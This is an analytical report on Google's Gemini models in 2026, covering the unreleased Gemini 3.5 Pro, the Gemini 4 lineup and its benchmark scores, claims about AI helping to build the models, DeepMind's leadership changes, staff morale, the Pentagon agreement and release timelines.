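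Other figures show that defaults alone did not drive the growth. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users had roughly doubled, so the average user was opening the app on more days. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that Gemini's share of American requests to seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not publish its sample size or a margin of error.

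Even frequent use is a poor measure of capability. In July 2026, when 950 million people were using the Gemini app, Pichai acknowledged that Google needed a more capable base model to catch up with its strongest rivals, according to The Decoder. Most people may not be using Google's best model. Since 9 October 2026, free accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the cheapest Gemini model in the app.

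## Why did Gemini 3.5 Pro not ship, and what did Gemini 4 bring?

Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and never released it. The best-supported explanation is that the model wasn't good enough at coding to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Google's only new general models came from its smaller, cheaper lines for seven months, until it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Argon and its successor, Carbon, brought Google back to roughly the level of its rivals, although some employees doubted that Argon performed as well in practice as it did in tests. Google has given two different accounts of how much AI contributed to the recovery.

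### A promise for June

Gemini 3.1 Pro put Google at the top of the Artificial Analysis index when it came out on 19 February 2026. On 19 May Google released 3.5 Flash, which became the default model in the Gemini app and in AI Mode. Google said in the announcement that it was already using 3.5 Pro internally and looked forward to "rolling it out next month" (PYMNTS, *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals*, 2026). Pichai also said in May that the next major model would come in June (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026).

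Google did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. On 16 July Bloomberg reported that Google was months behind schedule and was still trying to improve the model, especially at coding. Five days later Google announced 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is launching three new AI models*). Flash Cyber was for finding and patching software flaws, and only governments and trusted partners could use it. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September.

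In early September, Google's website still listed Gemini 3.5 Pro as coming soon, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. Later that month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over Google DeepMind in an August reshuffle, told a conference that Gemini 4 was close, as The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reports. Google then released Gemini 4 without releasing 3.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind has no model card for 3.5 Pro.

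### How far the Flash models got

The Flash models of that summer were competitive with rival models. Google reported that 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on nine of 16 benchmarks. SiliconANGLE reported that the model scored 73.7% on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, about a point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and a fraction of a point behind Opus 5.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* attributes the improvement partly to cybersecurity training and partly to a model that "works harder". On complex tasks, 3.8 Flash takes extra reasoning steps and calls tools repeatedly, which can use more tokens. Google therefore advised customers who cared most about efficiency to lower the effort setting or stay with 3.7 Flash.

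By the end of September, 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the flagship 3.1 Pro scored 30. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53, 12 points ahead of Google's best available model.

### Why 3.5 Pro stayed inside Google

Most explanations for the delay come from anonymous employees quoted in the press. Google confirmed in July that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners, but it didn't explain the delay in its published replies.

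Weak coding is the best-supported explanation for why Gemini 3.5 Pro did not ship. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) also singled out this reason from Bloomberg's account. It fits what outsiders could measure, since 3.1 Pro solved only about 4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4. It also fits Pichai's public acknowledgment that month that Google needed a more capable base model to catch up. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and keeping them cost-effective. That was true of the Flash models, but it didn't address the quality of 3.5 Pro's code.

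Bloomberg also reported that new training data had been disappointing. This could explain why several more months of work did not fix the problem, but nobody outside Google can check it.

Bloomberg's report also gave two organisational causes. Many layers of stakeholders had to prepare each model for release, and competing factions inside Google were building their own AI coding tools. The first cause doesn't fit well with Google's release of three Flash models in six weeks that summer. Approval may well be slower for a flagship, which goes into more demanding products and needs more safety testing, but it seems more likely to have delayed the model by weeks than to have stopped it. The rival coding projects are a more plausible cause, since they would have divided the people and computing power available for improving coding, the model's weakest skill.

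Google's spokesperson confirmed that the company was "productively engaged" with the US government on model testing and broader frameworks, but did not call this a reason for the delay. Argon also went through the government's voluntary pre-release process, and Google opened it to the public two weeks after announcing it. Such testing can delay a finished model, but it doesn't explain why Google would abandon one.

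A shortage of computing power is another possible cause, but the evidence is only indirect. In October Google attributed part of Argon's improvement to extra computing power, which suggests that earlier models would have benefited from more of it but doesn't show that a shortage stopped 3.5 Pro. Axios also reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind had contributed to the delay, though repeated delays could just as easily have caused the poor morale.

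None of this shows what happened to the model. Google may have used the work in Gemini 4 or started again from a new base.

### Four Gemini 4 models

Artificial Analysis described Argon as Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Google released Argon and Carbon first to approved cybersecurity defenders and about two weeks later to everyone else.

| Model | Announced | General release | Main purpose, according to Google |
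|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | Coding, office work in fields such as law and finance, cyber defence |
| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | Long tasks and cybersecurity |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | Everyday tasks and agents, at high speed and low cost |
| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | Complex coding and analysis at a lower price than Carbon |

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon as "our strongest model". In the Gemini app, Google at first offered it only to Ultra subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month in the United States. Google expects people to use Hydrogen the most. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it a "daily driver" for agents, and *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) gives its price as $1.50 per million tokens.

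Google also competed on price. Carbon's standard rates, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, are half those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Google halved them until the end of November. Franzen warned that a model with cheap tokens can still cost more if it needs more tokens, retries and human corrections to finish a job.

At the introductory price, Argon cost Artificial Analysis $1.99 per task, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. At the standard price, it would cost $3.98, about a fifth more than Astra, because it writes more than twice as many tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored only one point lower than Argon, was much cheaper than either.

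### How Argon and Carbon compared with their rivals

Google DeepMind published the following scores for Carbon, Argon and the main competing models. Some, including the Artificial Analysis index and Terminal-Bench scores, come from outside testers.

| Test | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0 | 59 | 50 | 57 | 58 | 49 |
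| Professional work (Vals Index) | 70.4% | 69.2% | 65.0% | 70.2% | – |
| Coding agents (FrontierSWE 2) | 61.2% | 55.0% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| Tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.2% | 57.1% | 59.1% | 59.6% | 52.0% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-2.1) | 81.5% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 76.8% |
| Work across business software (AutomationBench) | 53.9% | 51.3% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 31.4% |
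| Tracing links in very long texts (GraphWalks) | 96.2% | 84.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| Mathematics (RiemannBench) | 72.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| Repairing security flaws (CWE-bench) | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |

Carbon had the highest score on 14 of the 17 tests in Google's full table. Several of these leads were too small to matter, such as 0.2 points over Opus 5.5 on the Vals Index. Its clearest lead was on GraphWalks, where it beat Astra by 24 points on texts of 256,000 to a million tokens. That suggests progress in using the long context window, an old weakness of Gemini models.

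Argon's results look less impressive in the later table for Carbon than they did at its launch. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated check of Google's claims, counted 19 tests in the launch table and found Argon alone in first place on 13. Google ran ten of Argon's 19 tests itself. The Carbon table uses a different selection of tests, and in it Argon beats Astra on six, ties on one and loses on nine. Google had less reason to choose tests that suited Argon once it had a newer model to sell.

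Artificial Analysis's independent ranking also changed when its tests did, as had happened with Gemini 3 Pro. On 30 September, it scored Argon and Astra equally at 53, but Astra leads by seven points on version 5.0 of the index.

Carbon entered the Artificial Analysis index in first place, but it had lost the lead to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by the time Carbon became generally available on 10 November, a day after Fable's release. Neon then scored 61 on a slightly revised index, compared with 59 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's table for Neon did not include Fable 5.2.

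An agent's score can depend heavily on its harness, the program that runs the model. On SWE-sweep, a coding test, Neon scored 39.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 8.3% when each ran in its own company's harness. When both ran in the same simple harness, Neon scored 12.8% and Sol 11.6%. Nearly all of Neon's 31-point lead therefore came from combining the model with Google's harness. Customers who use that harness may get the benefit, but those who connect Neon to other software should expect a much smaller lead.

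Hydrogen beat both of its listed competitors, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, on seven of ten tests. Sonnet did better at terminal tasks, operating a computer, and scientific work in a terminal.

### A model that guesses less

Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 15% for Argon, the lowest among the leading models. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%.

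The improvement came with a small loss of knowledge, or at least of willingness to use it. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly, five points fewer than 3.1 Pro and 13 fewer than Astra. Argon and Astra still had almost the same overall score, 42 and 43, because Astra also gave more wrong answers. The published rates imply quite different behaviour:

| Result, calculated from the published figures | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
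|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong | about 8% | about 19% |
| Declined | about 43% | about 18% |

If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, Argon leads Astra by about 35 to 25. Astra is more useful for a user who checks every answer anyway.

### Employees' doubts about Argon

On the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees were disappointed with it. According to ifeng's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026), they thought Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but sometimes fell short of that standard in real work and struggled with some coding tasks. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate. Tulsee Doshi, Google DeepMind's head of Gemini products, told Axios that many employees were relying on Argon for "their hardest coding and research problems".

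Both descriptions can be true, because in a company as large as Google some teams will have found a new model useful and others will not. Later results give the doubters some support on coding. Argon came last of the five models on FrontierSWE 2 in Google's own table, ten points behind Astra, even though Google had presented it as the leader on DeepSWE. It is hard to say which test is closer to a programmer's daily work.

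Evidence on office work is also mixed. Argon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench with 78%, seven points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AA-Briefcase, another of the firm's tests, it met 65% of the grading criteria, more than any earlier model. Its analysis and presentation got lower marks, so an employee might find its reports worse than the main score implied.

Bloomberg's sources described Argon before its public release, so their complaints may not apply to Carbon. Carbon has since come second in two independent tests of agents and fifth on GDPx, which tests very hard professional tasks. Google had returned to the leading group, but a company choosing a model for difficult unsupervised work still had good reasons to consider Anthropic's and OpenAI's models first.

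### How much did AI help to build Gemini 4?

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In the strongest version, each round makes the next one faster. Google has made two statements about its own progress that seem to conflict.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

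In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster launches (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI systems now help Google's researchers design networks, adjust training settings, generate training data and find faults in new models, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and said Google would keep humans in charge of it.

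By September AI had written 91.3% of the code changes inside Google DeepMind, according to Google figures reported by Huxiu, but it had not replaced the researchers. Only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code into a project counted as fully autonomous, and even these could include one or two instructions from a person. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves.

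Faster coding also speeds up only part of a model's development. Suppose a model takes 100 days to develop, 30 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding then takes three days and the rest still takes 70, so development takes 73 days and is only about 1.4 times as fast. Huxiu makes the same argument about training runs that last for months and data centres that take years to build. AI can shorten those steps too if it finds more efficient training methods, but faster coding alone doesn't shorten them.

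The two statements could therefore both be true. AI could be a major source of recent gains while overall progress stays on its old trend, if the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. Google's October statement was about how fast capabilities improve, whereas Kavukcuoglu was also explaining how often Google releases models. Carbon came four weeks after Argon partly because Google developed it from Argon, which takes much less time than building a model from scratch.

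The accounts of Argon are hard to reconcile fully. In October Google attributed Argon's unusually good score to computing power and organisation, but in late November Kavukcuoglu gave AI much of the credit for the Gemini 4 series, which began with Argon. AI's contribution may have grown between the two statements, but the dates don't fully explain the difference, because Google had already written in September that long-running agents were helping to "recursively evaluate and refine" the 3.8 Flash models.

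The October account deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the reports of the interview include no figure for AI's contribution. But the account may already be out of date, because Carbon scored nine points more than Argon on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index, a large gain for four weeks. Google could test Kavukcuoglu's explanation by adding Carbon and Neon to its internal index and publishing how much computing power each needed. If they score well above the trend without a matching increase in computing power, AI's help would become a much better explanation than it was for Argon.

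## Who runs the Gemini program?

Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Gemini since 5 August 2026, when he took over daily management of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. He had probably been doing much of that job for a year. Gemini's three technical leads left Google that summer, one for OpenAI and two to start a company together. Some employees described burnout, frustration at trailing competitors and anger over a military contract, although Google says it was losing AI staff at a lower rate than a year earlier.

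### The first leaders

After the 2023 merger, Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean became its chief scientist. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind and kept running it from London after Google bought it in 2014 for about $650 million, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026). Dean had co-founded Google Brain in 2011.

The credits in the first Gemini technical report list Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu as program leads, responsible for organisation. Dean, from Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, from DeepMind, were responsible for technical direction. Others led the work on text, images, audio, training data, evaluation and infrastructure.

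The same credits list Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had given up his management role in 2019, as a core contributor with no leadership title. A founder's suggestions are hard for employees to ignore even without a title, and Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes an engineer who described Brin as "incredibly hands-on".

Noam Shazeer became the third technical lead in 2024. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, then left Google and started the chatbot company Character.ai. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

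### From research to release

At first, different Google divisions trained Gemini and built its chatbot. In October 2024, Google moved the app team, still led by Sissie Hsiao, into Google DeepMind, according to Analytics Insight. Josh Woodward later took over the app. After the move, the app team could pass users' complaints to the post-training researchers within the same division.

Search, Cloud and Android remained outside Google DeepMind, and in June 2025 Google gave Kavukcuoglu the job of connecting them to the lab. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) describes a memo in which Pichai named him chief AI architect, a new position. He reported to Pichai in that role and still reported to Hassabis as Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. He also moved from London to California, where Google has its headquarters. Google's *Koray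 Kavukcuoglu*, a profile from this period, describes him as responsible for both developing the models and building them into products.

It is less clear who approves a launch. Each first-generation version had to pass responsibility and safety reviews before Google wrote an internal model card for it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside groups also tested an early version, and Google's specialists passed the findings to the teams responsible for the model and for product policy. These procedures show who gives advice, but not who decides when researchers want more time and a product team wants a release. Pichai is the first person above both sides, so he presumably settles the hardest disagreements.

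### The change of August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* on 5 August that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting only to Pichai. He now oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Neither memo mentions who approves a launch.

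Dean left the same day to start Discovery Loop with Vinyals and two other Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company, the team could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

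| Person | Role at the start of summer 2026 | Role after 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Chair of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, chief AI architect of Google | Senior vice president of Google DeepMind, chief AI architect of Google |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google DeepMind, technical lead of Gemini | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
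| Oriol Vinyals | Technical lead of Gemini | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Noam Shazeer | Technical lead of Gemini | At OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Researcher, co-inventor of the protein model AlphaFold | At Anthropic |

Shazeer and Jumper had announced their departures in June, two days apart. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He did not lead Gemini, so his departure mattered more to Google's science and reputation than to the next model. Shazeer's departure hurt the program more directly. Google had spent billions less than two years earlier, partly to rehire him, and he left for its main competitor.

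Alphabet's shares fell about 4% after the August announcement. A Google spokesperson said Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of role were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean's exit may have changed the daily work less than his reputation suggests. The Information reported talk inside Google that he had become less central to Gemini.

### Did Hassabis leave the job, or had it already left him?

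In February 2026, Fortune (2026) still described Hassabis as running all of Google's AI initiatives, including Gemini. That was his formal position, but several later accounts suggest it no longer matched his work. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said he had gradually handed Gemini and the consumer products to Kavukcuoglu and that nobody had pushed him out. He got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and preferred scientific problems. The Information also reported that Kavukcuoglu had been running the laboratory day to day.

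Hassabis wrote in his memo that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". This suggests that those leads, rather than Hassabis, were already directing the work before that week.

But Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reports that Hassabis had earlier demanded and won more control, after Google had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people in 2024 because many were historically wrong. The app team's move into his laboratory later that year fits this account. Hassabis may have wanted control over Gemini in 2024 and grown tired of it by 2025. Google may also have preferred a more commercial manager and offered him a dignified way out. An engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

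Senior leaders at Google Cloud, which earns most of Google's AI revenue, were pleased with the change to Kavukcuoglu, who had worked with them more closely than Hassabis had. People who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money, though his allies at the company rejected this.

If Kavukcuoglu had been in charge of Gemini since mid-2025, he deserves much of the credit for Gemini 3 and shares responsibility for the failure to ship Gemini 3.5 Pro. One engineer traced that failure to Google giving too little priority to coding in the summer of 2025. Pichai therefore removed a layer between himself and the person who was probably already managing the problem, rather than bringing in someone new to fix it.

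Employees in London saw the reshuffle as a loss of independence. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving to California, and some saw Kavukcuoglu's title as a demotion for the laboratory, since Hassabis had been a chief executive. Google denied that power was shifting and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that Google DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research freedom. The London offices could still lose influence, however, because the person who runs Gemini now works at Google's headquarters and answers only to Google's chief executive.

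### How bad was morale?

Two weeks before the reshuffle, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) drew on conversations with half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees. "We're behind," one said of the company's models. Some blamed the low morale on Google's military contract, and others on always feeling a step behind competitors.

Nolan heard similar complaints from three current employees and one former employee. An engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people burn out when the rush never ends. Several staff contrasted Brin with Hassabis, whom they rarely saw. The engineer who praised Brin had never seen Hassabis walk around "the Gemini area" of the office. That would be a serious criticism of someone managing Gemini, but it is less surprising if Hassabis had already handed that job over. Google replied that Hassabis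 was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

The two articles draw on at most about ten anonymous sources, some of whom may have spoken to both reporters. The articles are good evidence that these complaints existed, but not of how common they were. People who are unhappy or have already left are also more likely to talk to a journalist.

Google disputed that low morale had harmed its models. It told Axios that attrition among its AI staff in the first half of 2026 was lower than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job at Google accepted. Attrition is the share of employees who leave, so losing Shazeer raises it no more than losing a new graduate. Dean and Vinyals also left after the period Google cited. The acceptance rate doesn't account for people who never applied.

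Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks careers through public information, reached a less favourable conclusion after analysing 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the results. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, Meta hired three for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22.

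Zeki's figures are consistent with Google's. If a laboratory cuts its hiring from 120 people to 20 while departures stay at ten, its ratio of hires to departures falls from 12:1 to 2:1. Young companies also tend to have high ratios because they are growing quickly from a small base. Zeki estimated that the number of researchers and engineers grew by 152% a year at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind.

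Google DeepMind may have gained specialists in language and multimodal models over the past year, even though Zeki reported a net loss of expertise in those fields. The firm reported a loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for every one who left, 100 departures would include about 19 specialists and the 200 arrivals would include about 31. The percentages also don't measure whether the newcomers were as good as the people they replaced.

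Where people went is more worrying for Google. A quarter of those who left in the past year joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Staff gave several reasons, including aggressive offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Alphabet can't offer the same kind of gain because it is already public.

### The agreement with the Pentagon

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US defense department use its models on classified networks for "any lawful governmental purpose". OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the same terms, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In response, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products.

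Many employees at Google DeepMind had expected a different outcome. One researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly promised not to give in to the Pentagon. The laboratory's history had also encouraged that expectation. A former employee wrote in Transformer that Hassabis had said the terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published principles against building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed those commitments in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the revised principles.

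More than 580 Google employees, including senior researchers at Google DeepMind, signed an open letter against the agreement. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, had campaigned against the agreement for months and tried to win Dean's support. He resigned in June. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

Google did not change its position and told employees in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military (Fortune, 2026). Protest had been more effective in 2018, when thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract, and Google gave it up (Fortune, 2026). The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures. Google also had more to lose by refusing, since its competitors had accepted the terms and the one company that refused them had lost the military's business.

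In May a group of employees in London began trying to form a union, the first formal attempt to do so at a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

It is unclear how many people left because of the agreement. Sources told Axios that it often came up in exit interviews, while Google denied that large numbers had left because of it. Both could be true, because someone leaving for a better-paid job may mention the agreement without having left over it. Turner, however, named the agreement as the trigger for his resignation.

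### What central control gained and cost

Putting research, models and products under fewer people has helped Google get its models to users. Gemini 3 reached Search the day it was released, five months after Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the job of connecting models with products. Under his sole leadership, Google released all four Gemini 4 models in quick succession.

Only part of the credit for Gemini 4 can go to the reshuffle. Google announced Argon eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over, but it had started training the new generation before the change. He may have helped to finish it faster, or shifted people and computing power towards coding. But the basic design and much of the training data must have come from when Hassabis, Dean and Vinyals still held their posts. A generation that Google starts and finishes under Kavukcuoglu will be a better test of his leadership.

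Central control also makes a wrong priority more damaging. Employees told both Axios and Nolan that Google neglected coding agents because it was defending Search against ChatGPT. That made sense for a company that depends on search advertising, but it didn't serve Cloud customers who wanted a good coding agent. Two independent laboratories might have chosen different priorities, though each would have had less computing power.

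Researchers also lost some freedom. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews of its papers and a six-month delay before publishing some strategically sensitive work on generative AI. These rules keep useful ideas from competitors, but they also make the lab less attractive to scientists, who build their reputations by publishing. A former engineer told Nolan that people had joined a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

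For example, by August 2026, 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper had left. The Financial Times reported that Google had given most of the original authors new work during the previous year, some of it on Gemini and some on subjects such as enzymes, genomics and nuclear fusion. Zeki found that the laboratory was gaining expertise in machine learning for science and in robotics, even as it lost some of the people who had made it famous.

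## How often does Google release Gemini models, compared with its rivals?

Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship about every nine and a half weeks. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, Google averaged about four months between flagships. Three times since 2024, it has gone almost eight months without releasing one. Counting smaller models, Google released about as many models as Anthropic. Google has also begun to retire models quickly, including a finished one that lasted only 56 days.

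### Three dates for one model

Lists of Gemini releases often mix three dates: when Google announced a model, when the public could first use it, and when Google declared it finished. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, these were 15 February, 9 April and 23 May 2024. In the table, public access means people could use the model in an app or the API without Google's individual approval, even if they had to pay.

| Model | Announced | First public access | General availability |
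|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 6 Dec 2023 | 6 Dec 2023 | 15 Feb 2024 |
| 1.0 Ultra | 6 Dec 2023 | 8 Feb 2024 | none listed |
| 1.5 Pro | 15 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 23 May 2024 |
| 1.5 Flash | 14 May 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 23 May 2024 |
| 2.0 Flash | 11 Dec 2024 | 11 Dec 2024 | 5 Feb 2025 |
| 2.0 Pro | 5 Feb 2025 | 6 Dec 2024 | never |
| 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 25 Mar 2025 | 17 Jun 2025 |
| 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 17 Apr 2025 | 17 Jun 2025 |
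| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | never |
| 3 Flash | 17 Dec 2025 | 17 Dec 2025 | none listed |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 19 Feb 2026 | none listed |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul 2026 | 21 Jul 2026 | 21 Jul 2026 |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug 2026 |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep 2026 | 2 Sep 2026 | 2 Sep 2026 |
| 4 Argon | 30 Sep 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 |
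| 4 Carbon | 28 Oct 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 |
| 4 Hydrogen | 12 Nov 2026 | 12 Nov 2026 | 12 Nov 2026 |
| 4 Neon | 18 Nov 2026 | 18 Nov 2026 | 18 Nov 2026 |

Most of the developer dates come from Google's release notes for the Gemini API and, from late October 2026 onward, from the copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The notes mistakenly date the preview of 1.5 Flash four days before Google announced the model, and they omit an experimental model called gemini-exp-1206. A forum thread linked from a post by Rakibul_Hasan2 (2026) shows that developers had noticed the omission by 10 December 2024. An older Google documentation page identifies gemini-exp-1206 as a version of Gemini 2.0 Pro, so the public could use that model two months before Google announced it by name.

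### The gaps between flagships

Correcting the dates substantially changes the first two intervals. The usual count starts from the announcement of 1.5 Pro, when only selected testers had access, and uses February 2025 as the date for 2.0 Pro.

| Interval | Usual count | First public versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro to 2.0 Pro | 356 days | 241 days |
| 2.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro | 48 days | 109 days |
| 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | 238 days | 238 days |
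| 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 93 days | 93 days |
| 3.1 Pro to 4 Argon | 236 days | 236 days |
| 4 Argon to 4 Carbon | 28 days | 28 days |

Google therefore did not take almost a year to follow 1.5 Pro and then release another flagship just seven weeks later. The 2026 gap, during which Google abandoned 3.5 Pro, is long by any count, since treating Argon's announcement as its release shortens it only to 223 days.

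The next table lists the rivals' flagship models from August 2025 onward. It leaves out coding models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and restricted ones such as Claude Mythos.

| OpenAI | Released | Gap | Anthropic | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 days | Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 days | Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 days |
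| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 days | Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 days | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 days | Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 days | Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 days | Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 days |

The longest gap was 97 days at OpenAI and 111 at Anthropic, less than half as long as each of Google's three longest.

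Some of the table's choices are debatable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 but then had to pull it back during a dispute with the US government, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. Without Fable 5, Anthropic's gap that summer becomes 96 days. The table also leaves out Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 because Fable ranks above Opus in Anthropic's range, although Opus 5.5 outscored Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. Counting them would make Anthropic's releases look even more frequent.

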